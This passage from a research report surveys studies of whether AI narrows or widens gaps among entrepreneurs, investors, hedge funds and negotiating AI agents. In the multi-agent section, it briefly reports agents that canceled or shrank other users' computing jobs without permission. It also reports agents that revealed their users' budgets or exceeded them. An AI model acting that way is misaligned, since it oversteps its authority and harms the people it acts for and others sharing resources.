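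The researchers then asked the owners about revenue and profit four times over about two months. On average, the AI assistant had no clear effect. The final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, was published in *Management Science*. It reports that the assistant lowered performance by nearly 10% for businesses that had been below the median beforehand, and may have raised it by over 15% for those above. The working paper had put the loss at about 8% and the gain at about 15%.

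With either set of figures, the ratio of the stronger businesses' earnings to the weaker ones' grew by about a quarter, and the absolute gap also widened. For example, a stronger business that earned three times as much as a weaker one at the start would earn nearly four times as much afterward.

The evidence that weaker businesses lost is stronger than the evidence that better ones gained. After adjusting for the number of results they tested, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain (lower values mean chance is a less likely explanation). The p-value for the difference between the two groups is also 0.02. The losses are relative to similar businesses without the AI assistant. Average profits rose during the study both with and without the assistant, so many of the weaker businesses may have grown more slowly rather than shrunk.

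The trial compares small businesses with one another, so it can't show whether a Kenyan kiosk would become more or less competitive with a supermarket chain. Before the trial, even an owner near the top of the sample made only about $340 a month.

### The same advice, different choices

Stronger owners might have gained more because they used the assistant more, asked better questions or received better answers. Otis and colleagues could check each explanation because they had the full text of the conversations.

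Differences in use did not explain the gap between weaker and stronger owners. About 88% of the weaker owners and 84% of the stronger ones asked at least one question. The weaker owners sent an average of 18.6 messages, compared with 15.5 for the stronger ones, although this difference could be due to chance.

Strong and weak performers also asked similar questions, most often about new business ideas, and then about subjects such as farming, finances and finding customers. To look for subtler differences, the researchers trained a statistical model on most owners' messages and used it to predict whether each remaining owner was a strong or weak performer. The predictions were right 49.2% of the time, slightly worse than always choosing the more common group. When they repeated the test on the AI's answers, the predictions were right 48.2% of the time. With so few owners, the tests could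 have missed small differences, but large ones are unlikely.

The groups did differ in what they changed about their businesses. Among weaker owners without AI, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes. Access to AI raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners with AI described more unusual changes, such as selling a new car-wash detergent, renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another power source for blackouts.

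A discount can easily cost more than it brings in. If a cup of tea costs 15 shillings to make and sells for 20, cutting the price by a tenth, to 18, reduces the profit on each cup from 5 shillings to 3. The owner then has to sell two-thirds more tea to make the same total profit.

The average owner received nearly 24 suggestions, far more than anyone could carry out. Differences in how well owners choose among them can produce a gap in profits. Suppose each owner carries out one suggestion, and that good suggestions raise profit by 10%, bad ones lower it by 10% and useless ones change nothing. A stronger owner picks a good one 60% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, while a weaker owner does the reverse. On average, the stronger owner's profit rises by 5% and the weaker owner's falls by 5%, so the average effect across both is zero. If every suggestion were good, both would gain 10%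 and their ability to choose would not matter.

In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, the stronger owners had better payoff judgment. But the trial can't fully separate judgment from money. An owner needs some cash to buy gaming accessories to rent out, but none to cut prices. Some weaker owners might have recognized the better suggestion but been unable to afford it.

Otis and colleagues call their analysis of the text exploratory. It shows fairly convincingly that the two groups acted differently after similar conversations. It is less certain that discounts and advertising caused the losses, because participants were given the assistant by lottery but chose which advice to follow.

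### Startups that learned where to use AI

If the main difficulty is choosing what to do with AI, teaching people to choose should help. Hyunjin Kim, who ran the nail salon trial, and Rembrand Koning, who worked on the Kenyan study, tested this with Dahyeon Kim. *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) covers their trial of 515 young, fast-growing companies in an online training program in the fall of 2025.

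Buteau's *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* describes a trial that gave every company access to leading AI models and technical training, including about $25,000 in credits and software and a three-hour class each week. A lottery then assigned 260 companies to weekly workshops on general methods for building a business and 255 to weekly workshops on how other firms had reorganized their work around AI.

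One of those firms, FazeShift, helps businesses collect money customers owe them. This used to take eight steps, with a clerk copying information between spreadsheets, accounting software, a bank's website and email. FazeShift had AI carry out the whole sequence and left people to handle the exceptions, rather than just giving the clerk an AI assistant to write the emails faster.

Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* points out that if a job has ten equally long steps and AI doubles the speed of one, the whole job takes only 5% less time. The gain is larger if AI makes it possible to remove several steps.

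The companies that studied these examples found 44% more uses for AI than the others, especially in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times as much revenue. Since both groups had the same AI, the trial measures the value of knowing where to use it. There was no group without AI, so the results don't show how much the AI itself helped.

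Under Agrawal and colleagues' model, the workshops may not have had to change the founders' judgment much to produce the difference in uses between the two groups. Nielsen reports an average of 8.8 uses in the group that studied AI and 6.1 in the other. If each use counts as one improvement, the chance of spotting another improvement, γ, is about 0.90 for the first group and 0.86 for the second. The comparison is rough because the companies stopped reporting when the program ended, not when they ran out of ideas.

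The companies that studied AI examples also asked for 39.5% less outside investment, a reduction of about $220,000. Knowing where to use AI may have reduced how much money these young companies needed, which would help founders without rich backers compete. But these amounts were the founders' own estimates, and they might turn out to need more.

### Large gains for a few companies

The gains in revenue and investment were largest at the 90th percentile of companies and above, so an average can mislead readers about most companies. Suppose nine companies in a group of ten each earn $1,000 and the tenth earns $11,000, for a total of $20,000. In a second group, nine companies also earn $1,000 each, but the tenth earns $29,000. The second group's total is $38,000, 1.9 times as much, although nine of its ten companies earn the same as those in the first group. The real gains were less concentrated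 than this, since the workshops also helped more companies find their first customers.

Percentiles at the end of a program compare the most successful companies in one group with the most successful in the other, wherever those companies started. They therefore don't show that AI again favored the companies that were ahead at the beginning.

The researchers checked separately whether companies that were ahead at the start gained more, and found that they did not. Thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, quotes a passage from the study that gives weak evidence of the opposite. The effect on gaining customers was 19.6 percentage points larger for companies that didn't have any yet, partly because a company that already has customers can't gain its first one.

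The workshops therefore seem to have spread companies further apart without systematically favoring those already ahead, which fits neither equalization nor reinforcement very well. A few companies pulled away from the rest, but early success did not predict which ones.

Perhaps a founder's judgment could have predicted how much the company gained from the workshop. Under the plan that Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, each company got a starting score from 0 to 3, with one point each for having revenue, outside investment and a finished product. This score is a poor measure of judgment. Two founders with no revenue can differ greatly in how well they see what AI could do for them, and the one who sees it better may have gained more from the same workshop. In Kenya, earlier profits may have been a better guide to judgment, because every owner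 was already running a business.

The revenue result also calls for some caution. Kim and colleagues listed revenue as a secondary outcome, behind the number of AI uses, overall progress and whether the company was still operating six months later. A few very successful startups can greatly change average revenue. The companies reported their own progress over about ten weeks, which is too short to tell whether the difference lasted. It is unclear whether the workshops would help a large corporation, where reorganizing work means persuading many more people.

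### Why the trials disagree

The table compares five of the studies by what people did, how researchers measured success and which AI they used.

| Study | Work | Measure | AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents | Answering customers | Issues resolved per hour | Early GPT model, 2020–2021 | Novices |
| Noy and Zhang | Short writing task | Graded quality and time | ChatGPT, early 2023 | People with low initial scores |
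| Argentina | Diagnosing a business problem | Graded reply | GPT-4.1, 2025 | Less educated people |
| Kenya | Running a small business | Revenue and profit | GPT-4, 2023 | Better-performing businesses |
| Startups | Building a company | Tasks, customers and revenue | Leading models, 2025 | A few companies, not mainly those ahead at the start |

Weaker users gained most with both the oldest model in the table and one from 2025, so the age of the AI doesn't explain the pattern, though it may explain part of the result in Kenya. The institute at Harvard describes that trial as research "from early in the generative AI era". The assistant had only what owners typed to work with, and it gave a list of suggestions even when they had said little about their business. A current assistant can examine a shop's sales records or ask about its costs before recommending a discount. Doing so reliably would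 supply some of the judgment that weaker owners lacked, and the gap might narrow. Owners would still have to share the records and act on the advice.

The kind of task seems to matter more. In the trials that narrowed gaps, participants worked on problems someone else had chosen. Otis and colleagues argue that the AI's suggestions in such trials tend to be either all useful or all harmful, so it makes little difference which one a person picks. The consultants' results fit this argument, since AI helped on the tasks that suited it and did harm on the one designed to mislead it. In Kenya, the AI gave a mix of good and bad suggestions, and a discount could be right for one shop but wrong for the next.

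How researchers measure success also affects the result. A graded memo has a maximum score, which limits how far the best writers can outscore the others. In Argentina, scores with AI still varied widely, so this limit does not fully explain why the gap narrowed there. Revenue has no maximum, and one successful product can earn more than a hundred modest ones combined. A grader also judges a business proposal only on paper, so the grade does not reflect the money an owner would lose by following bad advice.

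These differences occurred together, so the trials can't show how much each one contributed. A cleaner test would give the same owners the same assistant for two kinds of work, such as writing an advertisement for a discount someone else had chosen and deciding for themselves whether to offer one. If weaker owners caught up on the first task but not the second, judgment would be the likely reason.

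Even if AI narrows a performance gap in a trial, the result may be weak evidence of who gains at work, because people with different skills usually have different jobs. Lichtinger gives the example of a law firm, where a junior lawyer drafts memos while a partner deals with clients and plans strategy. If AI drafts memos well, it will help the junior more in a trial where both write one. But the firm may then hire fewer juniors. Lichtinger and a coauthor found that after companies adopted generative AI, their junior employment fell sharply compared with companies that did not, while senior employment barely changed. Their study was not a randomized trial, and companies already planning to hire fewer juniors may have been more likely to adopt AI.

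The Argentine trial suggests that AI could also let many people without degrees do some office work that employers now reserve for graduates. Lichtinger expects the added competition for graduates to reduce pay differences. For that to happen, employers would have to stop requiring degrees for this work.

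## Trading records of large and small investors

Relative to the whole market, investors' gains and losses from picking shares add up to zero before costs, so one trader's better information usually costs another trader money, as it did when hedge funds bought the parking-lot counts. Trading is also well documented, since exchanges log the time and price of every trade and large American investment managers report their holdings each quarter.

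Trading records don't show which tools a trader used and often don't identify the trader, so researchers have relied on natural experiments, using the date a tool arrived or the hours when it stopped working. Since the early 1990s, investors have gained cheap access to online company filings, then to machine-readable filings, and then to generative AI.

### Company filings go online

American companies file annual reports and other documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. In the early 1990s the SEC received about 700,000 paper filings a year, and the public could read them at only three places, in Washington, New York and Chicago. Between 1993 and 1996 the SEC moved companies in stages to EDGAR, an electronic system that put their filings online.

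*Informing the Market* (Gao and Huang, 2020) used EDGAR's staggered phase-in to separate its effect from other changes in the market. Once a company's filings were online, individual investors' trades in its shares became better predictors of later returns. The improvement was greatest among individuals with internet access, which few households had at the time. Individuals made about 31% of the download requests during the phase-in, so many were using the system directly.

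This is good evidence that individuals gained, but it doesn't show that they caught up with professionals, who could download the same filings and had analysts to read them.

### Filings that a computer can read

In 2009, the SEC began requiring companies to label the figures in their financial statements in a format called XBRL, starting with about 500 of the largest companies. A program can use the labels to collect, for example, the revenue of a thousand companies without anyone copying it by hand. The SEC expected the labels to help small investors.

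*Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate* (2014), by Elizabeth Blankespoor, Brian Miller and Hal White, compared those companies with others that didn't yet have to comply. It reported that in the first year, spreads, the gaps between buying and selling prices, widened around the labeled companies' annual reports, and trading fell, especially in small trades. As with the parking-lot counts, the wider spreads suggest that well-equipped investors had increased their advantage. The effect seemed to weaken in later years.

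In *Leveling the Playing Field Between Large and Small Institutions* (2018), Nilabhra Bhattacharya, Young Jun Cho and Jae Kim found that small institutions became more responsive to the news in annual reports, relative to large ones, and better at picking stocks around the time of the filings.

Both results can be true. A small fund employs people who can load labeled data into a spreadsheet, and before XBRL it had to pay for the data or type it in. A large fund could already afford that, so the labels saved it less. An individual investor in 2009 probably had neither the software nor a reason to learn the format. XBRL could therefore help small institutions catch up with large ones while leaving individuals further behind both.

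### Individuals catch up with short sellers

A chatbot removes much of the difficulty of reading a filing because it can explain it in ordinary language. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) surveyed 2,175 individual investors and found that nearly half already used generative AI, mostly to gather and interpret information. AI summaries can also encourage investors to take part in company meetings. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) reports a field experiment that gave investors AI summaries of annual reports during companies' virtual meetings. Investors asked these companies 46% more questions than they asked comparison companies, and the questions were more likely to come from less experienced investors.

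*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study of whether individuals' trades changed too. Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou examined 19 years of earnings calls, the quarterly meetings where executives discuss a company's results. A transcript averages about 7,000 words. They used ChatGPT to rate how positive each call was, then checked whether investors traded in the direction the rating implied.

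Short sellers, who are mostly professionals, had traded in line with these judgments since at least 2010. Individual investors began doing so almost immediately after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. During ChatGPT outages, the match between its judgments and individuals' trades almost disappeared. The match should have continued during the outages if some other change in 2022 had caused it.

The evidence about short sellers is less convincing. Martin takes their earlier trades as a sign that they already used AI. But ChatGPT may have learned during training what later happened to many of these companies. If that influenced its assessment of old calls, good traders' past decisions would match its judgments even if the traders had never used AI. This problem doesn't explain why individuals' trades changed when they did.

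Trading in the same direction as a short seller also doesn't guarantee the same profit. A professional investor's program can process a transcript within seconds, while an individual may ask a chatbot about it that evening, after the price has moved.

Toghrul Aghbabali, Kee Chung and Sahn-Wook Huh looked at share trading for signs that the gap had narrowed. They scored companies by how much an AI model could help a nonexpert understand their filings, and those with detailed and complex filings scored highest. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* reports that after ChatGPT's release, trading by better-informed investors declined in these companies' shares, and trading costs fell. ChatGPT influenced trading on good news more than on bad news, perhaps because people react to bad news before they analyze it.

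Lower trading costs help everyone who buys or sells the shares, including people who never use AI. They don't show which investors earned more.

### Large hedge funds gain and others mostly do not

*Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared professional investors with one another and found a widening gap. Few funds say how they use AI, so the researchers inferred it from changes in the funds' holdings. They first measured how well ordinary facts, such as a company's size and recent returns, explained what each fund bought and sold. They then added ChatGPT's answers to 14 questions about each company's earnings call, such as whether the company expected to hire more people. If the ordinary facts explained 15% of the variation in a fund's trades and adding the answers raised this to 40%, the fund's reliance on AI would be 25 percentage points.

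By this method, about 21% of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022 and nearly 60% in 2024. A survey of 33 of the funds gave similar figures. After the new models arrived, a hedge fund at the 75th percentile of reliance on generative AI earned risk-adjusted returns 0.45 to 0.87 percentage points higher per quarter than one at the 25th. Sheng and colleagues round this to 2% to 4% a year.

The gains were concentrated among large, old and active hedge funds, while small, young and less active ones showed no clear gains. Skilled staff made a large difference. For each standard deviation increase in reliance on AI, quarterly returns rose by about 1.3 percentage points at hedge funds that had advertised AI jobs before ChatGPT, compared with about 0.25 points at others. At investment companies that didn't run hedge funds, raw returns fell as reliance on AI increased, and only one risk-adjusted measure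 showed weak evidence of a benefit.

ChatGPT is cheap, but the other resources needed to benefit from it are therefore expensive. Over 70% of the surveyed hedge funds said that having the necessary expertise in-house was at least moderately challenging. But mutual funds face tighter rules than hedge funds on what they can buy, so their weaker results may not come from a lack of skill.

### Did ChatGPT cause the hedge funds' gains?

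The measure of reliance makes every fund appear to rely on ChatGPT at least a little, because adding information to a statistical model always improves its fit, as Goyal (2025) pointed out at a conference. For a fund that trades 60 stocks, 14 columns of random numbers would on average explain about a quarter of what the ordinary facts left unexplained. But random error alone would not explain why reliance began to predict better returns only after the new models arrived. Sheng and colleagues also identified early users with a test that allows for chance, and these funds too performed better after the models arrived.

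Goyal also noted that a fund that always did the opposite of what ChatGPT suggested would count as relying on it heavily. Sheng and colleagues later found that trades that agreed with the AI's recommendations returned 2.57% a quarter, compared with 0.35% for those that disagreed. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because they inferred each recommendation from how the same fund usually responded to the scores. If a fund tended to sell companies that ChatGPT rated highly, selling them would count as following the recommendation.

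The hedge fund results are also hard to reconcile with those for short sellers. Goyal asked why hedge funds' trades did not resemble ChatGPT's judgments before 2022 if both were good at predicting returns. Chang and colleagues found that short sellers' trades did resemble ChatGPT's judgments. The difference may come from timing. Chang and colleagues studied trading around the calls, whereas Sheng and colleagues compared a fund's trades with ChatGPT's answers from the previous quarter, so funds that reacted to a call within days could look as if they had ignored it.

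ChatGPT outages offered another test of whether the tool caused the gains. In their January 2025 draft, Sheng and colleagues reported that the benefit of relying on AI was 64% to 80% smaller in quarters with many outages. Only two quarters counted as having many, and only 13 of the 42 outages through early 2024 lasted more than an hour. It would be surprising if so little lost time removed most of a quarter's advantage. In the August version, which covers a longer period, they found a clear reduction on only two of four measures of return and called the evidence weak. About 80% of the surveyed funds said outages had no noticeable effect on their work.

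The return figures cover only the American shares that funds must disclose. They leave out fees and bets against shares, so a fund's clients may not have received the whole gain.

### The same earnings call, two kinds of reader

Individuals also differ in how much they gain from AI. LeCompte, in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, summarizes *AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality* (2024), in which Alex Kim and colleagues divided participants into sophisticated and unsophisticated investors. They randomly assigned participants to read a raw transcript of an earnings call, a simple GPT-4o summary, or a more technical GPT-4o summary. The transcripts were anonymous, so participants couldn't look up what had happened to the company. Participants then predicted whether the company's earnings would rise or fall and divided an imaginary $1,000 among two similar companies and cash.

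Compared with the raw transcript, a summary matched to the reader's knowledge made forecasts 18% more accurate for sophisticated participants and 7% more accurate for unsophisticated ones. If both groups had started equally accurate, the sophisticated group would have ended about 10% more accurate. If the sophisticated group started ahead, its lead grew in both relative and absolute terms.

Most trials that set everyone the same task found the opposite. One possible reason is that in this task, someone who reads a summary still has to judge what falling margins or a delayed factory mean for next year's profit. The two groups' matched summaries also differed, and the technical one may have contained more useful detail. A novice might not have understood the technical summary, so giving everyone the same text would not necessarily close the gap.

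An investor who can't evaluate a forecast may also trust a bad one. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024) reports that the SEC penalized two advisory firms that year for misleading claims about AI-powered forecasts. Neither firm had a working AI model, but investors had acted on their recommendations.

### How common use erases an advantage

Suppose a share trades at $100 and an AI model's analysis of an earnings call implies it is worth $104. If only one fund has the model, it can buy at close to $100 and gain almost $4 per share. If fifty funds have it, they compete to buy until the price reaches $104, and most of them gain very little. Investors without the tool lose most from unequal access if they trade while only a few others have it.

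Sheng and colleagues found signs of this process. In 2022, when about a fifth of hedge funds used generative AI, spreads were wider for shares that AI-reliant funds traded heavily. The effect was seven times as large on days when companies announced earnings, when quick analysis is most valuable. By 2024, spreads for these shares were no longer wider on announcement days and, if anything, had narrowed. The shares' prices also came to reflect earnings news faster.

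The funds' advantage may fade too. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) examines hedge funds that use AI to make investment decisions, a practice that has grown since the early 2010s. These funds outperformed others in the early years, but their lead shrank over time, even among the first to adopt. If the same happens with generative AI, the high returns of 2022 to 2024 may be temporary gains for early users, though large funds may also be the first to get the next tool.

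### When investors make the same mistake

When many investors use the same tool, it can also create a new problem by making their errors alike, even if they don't copy one another. If 100 investors each misjudge a share's value by about $10 in random directions, their average error is only about $1, because most of the mistakes cancel out. If all 100 rely on the same chatbot and it is wrong by $10, their average error is $10.

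Different chatbots may give similar advice. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all recommended portfolios with few assets and favored large technology companies that had received a lot of media attention.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studies trading during 21 complete ChatGPT outages that occurred while American markets were open in 2023 and 2024. For 2,340 stocks, it compares each five-minute interval during an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Individuals' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, so some of them evidently used ChatGPT while trading.

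Share prices also moved together less when ChatGPT was down. A single common pattern explained 11.4% of the movement across the market during outages, compared with 17% at other times. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%, more than twice as much as company-specific volatility did. Investors can reduce company-specific risk by owning many different shares, but not market-wide risk.

To find out whether individuals were acting on good information or making the same mistake, He examined later price changes. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by individuals preceded a further price fall over the next few minutes and a recovery within about three days. This pattern weakened or disappeared during outages. The recovery suggests that individuals had overreacted and sold too cheaply, which benefited whoever bought from them. Buying showed no such pattern, and the statistical evidence on selling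 is weak. The overreaction was smaller for companies with a lot of recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT's answers varied more when it had more to draw on.

The market-wide figures also rest on less evidence than 1.6 million observations would normally provide, because market volatility at any moment is the same for every stock. A few unusually quiet afternoons among the 21 outages could therefore have a large influence. Individuals do only part of the market's trading, so it would also be surprising if a 5.6% drop in their trading reduced market volatility by more than a quarter. The data include no records of individual accounts or of what anyone asked ChatGPT.

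Another study of outages, by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, supports a more favorable interpretation. They found, much as He did, that trading volume, price swings and the effect of trades on prices all fell during outages. But they concluded that outages reduce informed trading and that trading with AI makes prices more accurate in the long run. Their results were stronger for companies owned by institutions that trade often, so professionals may account for part of the effects of ChatGPT outages. Both interpretations could be partly right if professionals lose a useful source of analysis while individuals lose a source of shared mistakes.

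The balance may depend on how many people use the tool. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a theoretical model in which AI first makes the market more efficient by adding information to trades, but shared errors begin to outweigh that information as adoption spreads. Hedge funds may be better protected from shared errors than individuals. Chen and colleagues found that returns at AI hedge funds moved together less than those at other hedge funds, possibly because the funds build different systems or use different data.

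Where AI is used also matters. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, used detection software to find AI-written posts on two investing websites. Seeking Alpha pays its authors, and editors review every article. WallStreetBets, a forum on Reddit, publishes posts without review. On Seeking Alpha, strongly positive AI-written articles preceded returns of about 0.35% over the following week, which did not later reverse, and spreads narrowed. On WallStreetBets, AI-written posts tended to follow surges of buying by individuals and to precede higher volatility and extreme price jumps. The study can't show that AI caused either outcome, because people chose when to use it. But editors may be a complementary asset that individual investors can share, since one editor's review protects thousands of readers.

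### Different comparisons, different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers compared.

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Huang | Individuals before and after online filings | Returns following their trades | Individuals improved |
| Blankespoor, Miller and White | Better- and worse-informed traders in the same shares | Spreads and trading volume | Gap widened at first |
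| Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim | Small and large institutions | Response to annual reports and stock picking | Gap narrowed |
| Chang and colleagues | Individuals and short sellers | Direction of trades | Gap narrowed |
| Aghbabali and colleagues | Better- and worse-informed traders in the same shares | Informed trading and trading costs | Gap narrowed |
| Sheng and colleagues | Hedge funds and other funds; large and small hedge funds | Returns on disclosed holdings | Gap widened |
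| Alex Kim and colleagues | Sophisticated and unsophisticated individuals | Accuracy of forecasts | Sophisticated gained more |
| He | Individuals with and without ChatGPT available | Similarity of trades and later price reversals | Shared overreaction |

These results can be consistent with each other. Suppose individuals, small funds and large funds each own a third of the market. At first, individuals trail the market by 2% a year, small funds match it and large funds beat it by 2%. After a new tool arrives, individuals and small funds both trail by 1.5%, and large funds lead by 3%. A study comparing individuals with small funds would find that the gap between them had closed, while one comparing small funds with large funds would find a gap that had grown from 2 points to 4.5. Individuals would trail the market by less than before but would be slightly further behind the large funds.

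To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to follow all three groups over the same period and know who used AI for which trades. Those records are split between brokers, which have the trades, and AI companies, which have the conversations.

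## AI agents of unequal strength and who can obtain the best

Investors who ask a chatbot about an earnings call still place their own trades. An AI agent can make a deal for its user, and the person on the other side may have an agent too. The result may then depend on whose agent is better, and on who could obtain the better one.

### A market run by agents

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a secondhand market that the AI company Anthropic ran for 69 employees of its San Francisco office for one week in December 2025. Anthropic's model, Claude, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their AI agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals without consulting the employees, who met afterward to exchange the goods. The agents made 186 deals worth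 just over $4,000.

Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, whose deals did not count. In two of the four versions, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant was randomly assigned either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know which version was real or how the versions differed.

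| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 points higher, but possibly by chance |

Each price difference was 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

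One person's better price comes at another's expense, so this part of the advantage was a gain in power. The extra deals are harder to interpret. The real market produced 186 deals and the other three averaged 199, even though two of them included Haiku agents. Weak agents don't seem to have reduced trade overall, so Opus users may have taken some of their extra deals from Haiku users.

Clever instructions did not make up for a weak agent. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no clear effect on whether their items sold. It also had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for these sellers' higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's instructions affect how well their agents perform.

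### Did people notice?

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four versions and ranked them. Of the 28 people who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

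Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents got worse deals without noticing, but twenty-eight people are too few to rule out a modest preference for Opus. Participants may also have cared more about what they got than about saving $2.50. One agent, which had little information about its owner's belongings, bought him the same snowboard he already had. Participants could compare four sets of results. In an ordinary market they would see only one, so a disadvantage would be even harder to spot.

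The volunteers worked for an AI company and were trading with colleagues, so they may have been more trusting than most people. The price estimates cover only items that sold, so they may overstate how much better Opus agents bargained if those agents were also better at finding promising buyers and sellers. Anthropic sells both models and benefits if customers think a better agent is worth paying for. Because a lottery decided who got the better agent, the experiment is good evidence that agent quality affects prices, but it can't show that rich people or large companies would get the better agents.

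### Shoppers against merchants

A merchant usually knows more than a shopper about what a product costs. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate between AI agents. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. They took turns until the buyer's agent accepted or rejected the deal, or until 30 rounds had passed.

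DeepSeek-R1 was the strong agent, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were the weak ones. When a weak agent bought from a strong one, the buyer paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than when both agents were strong. When a weak agent sold to a strong one, the seller received 9.5% less on average, and 14% less in the worst case.

A lower price would reduce a seller's profit by a larger percentage than it reduces the price. If a product costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 9.5% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50, or nearly in half. Zhu and colleagues are most concerned about shoppers who use a small model on a phone to negotiate with merchants that have large models. But their results suggest a small supplier selling to a large retailer could lose much more than a shopper would.

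The shoppers' loss of about 2% is also much smaller than the 12% in Anthropic's market. One possible reason is that even a weak agent can refuse to pay much more than the retail price of a new phone, whereas a used bicycle has no official price. Still, when given a generous budget, several models revealed it to the seller and then paid more than the retail price. Agents also generally bargained less hard when they had more to spend, so rich users could get worse deals.

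Weaker agents were less reliable as well as worse at bargaining. The smallest model in the main experiment exceeded its buyer's budget about 12% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the leading models.

These were simulations, and GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs. The percentages come from average payments in dollars, so houses affect them far more than phones do. The models are also old, and the gap between GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 is unusually wide. The stronger agent was not reserved for large companies, since DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model that anyone can download, although running it takes far more computing power than a phone has. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, is a commercial product.

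### When everyone has an equally good agent

Giving everyone the same agent would remove the difference in quality but might leave the whole group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each person had an agent with groups in which a single coordinator agent served everyone.

In one of four simulated settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the work completed, as a percentage of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator scored 64%. Separate agents scored 30% when they could send each other messages and 7% when they could not.

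Larger groups did worse partly because many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run.

The agents sometimes did well without a coordinator. In a simulated clinic, patients' agents competed for urgent appointments, and each success required finding a new time for the patient who lost a slot. Separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. With clearer instructions, such as booking the appointment before ending the call, the separate agents reached 95.3%. In the computing setting, adding a lead agent to direct the others also helped.

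Identical agents can also interfere with each other because they reason alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources* illustrates this with groups of nine agents that had the same information and eight jobs to complete.

In that 2026 experiment, groups of nine agents running on a model called Sol completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all the agents received the same random number and 7.3 when each received a different one. The different numbers gave the agents a reason to make different choices. Investors who rely on the same chatbot have a similar problem, since they can all make the same mistakes.

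Paliskara and colleagues measured results for whole groups, so their experiments don't show which users gained power over others. They suggest that whoever runs a coordinator could become powerful. A clinic's own agent might serve patients better than fifty competing agents, but the clinic would then decide whose request counts as urgent. The benefits of computing in American city halls also tended to go to the people who controlled the system.

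### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality*, first published in October 2025, separates three ways in which access to agents can differ.

*Availability* is whether someone can use an agent at all. A company may not offer the agent in their country, or they may lack the money, language skills or technical knowledge to use it.

An agent's quality includes its intelligence, speed, reliability and temperament, as well as the other systems it can use. To do more than advise, an agent needs access to systems such as a bank or a private database. Falling prices may therefore make intelligence cheap while the owners of banks, databases and software platforms still decide what an agent can do with it.

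*Quantity* is the number of agents someone can run. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a costly flaw in a contract. If ten agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 65%. If they are copies that search the same way, the chance stays close to 10%. Several varied weaker agents can therefore sometimes outperform one stronger agent, but paying for more copies of the same agent may add little.

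Everyone in Anthropic's experiment had one agent, so only the agents' quality varied. A real company could have a better agent than its customers and also run thousands of them, so the experiment may understate the company's advantage. But *Agentic Inequality* notes that cheap agents could also compare prices, detect deceptive offers and claim public benefits for people who now struggle with the forms. The paper doesn't predict which effect will be larger, and it says researchers have hardly begun to measure who has which agents.

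### Yesterday's AI gets cheap

The strongest evidence for equal access is the fall in prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize research by Epoch AI on five tests of mathematics, science and games. For each test, the researchers tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score over time. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

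In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. A small organization that could afford 1,000 such questions in early 2025 could afford more than 700,000 on the same budget by mid-2026.

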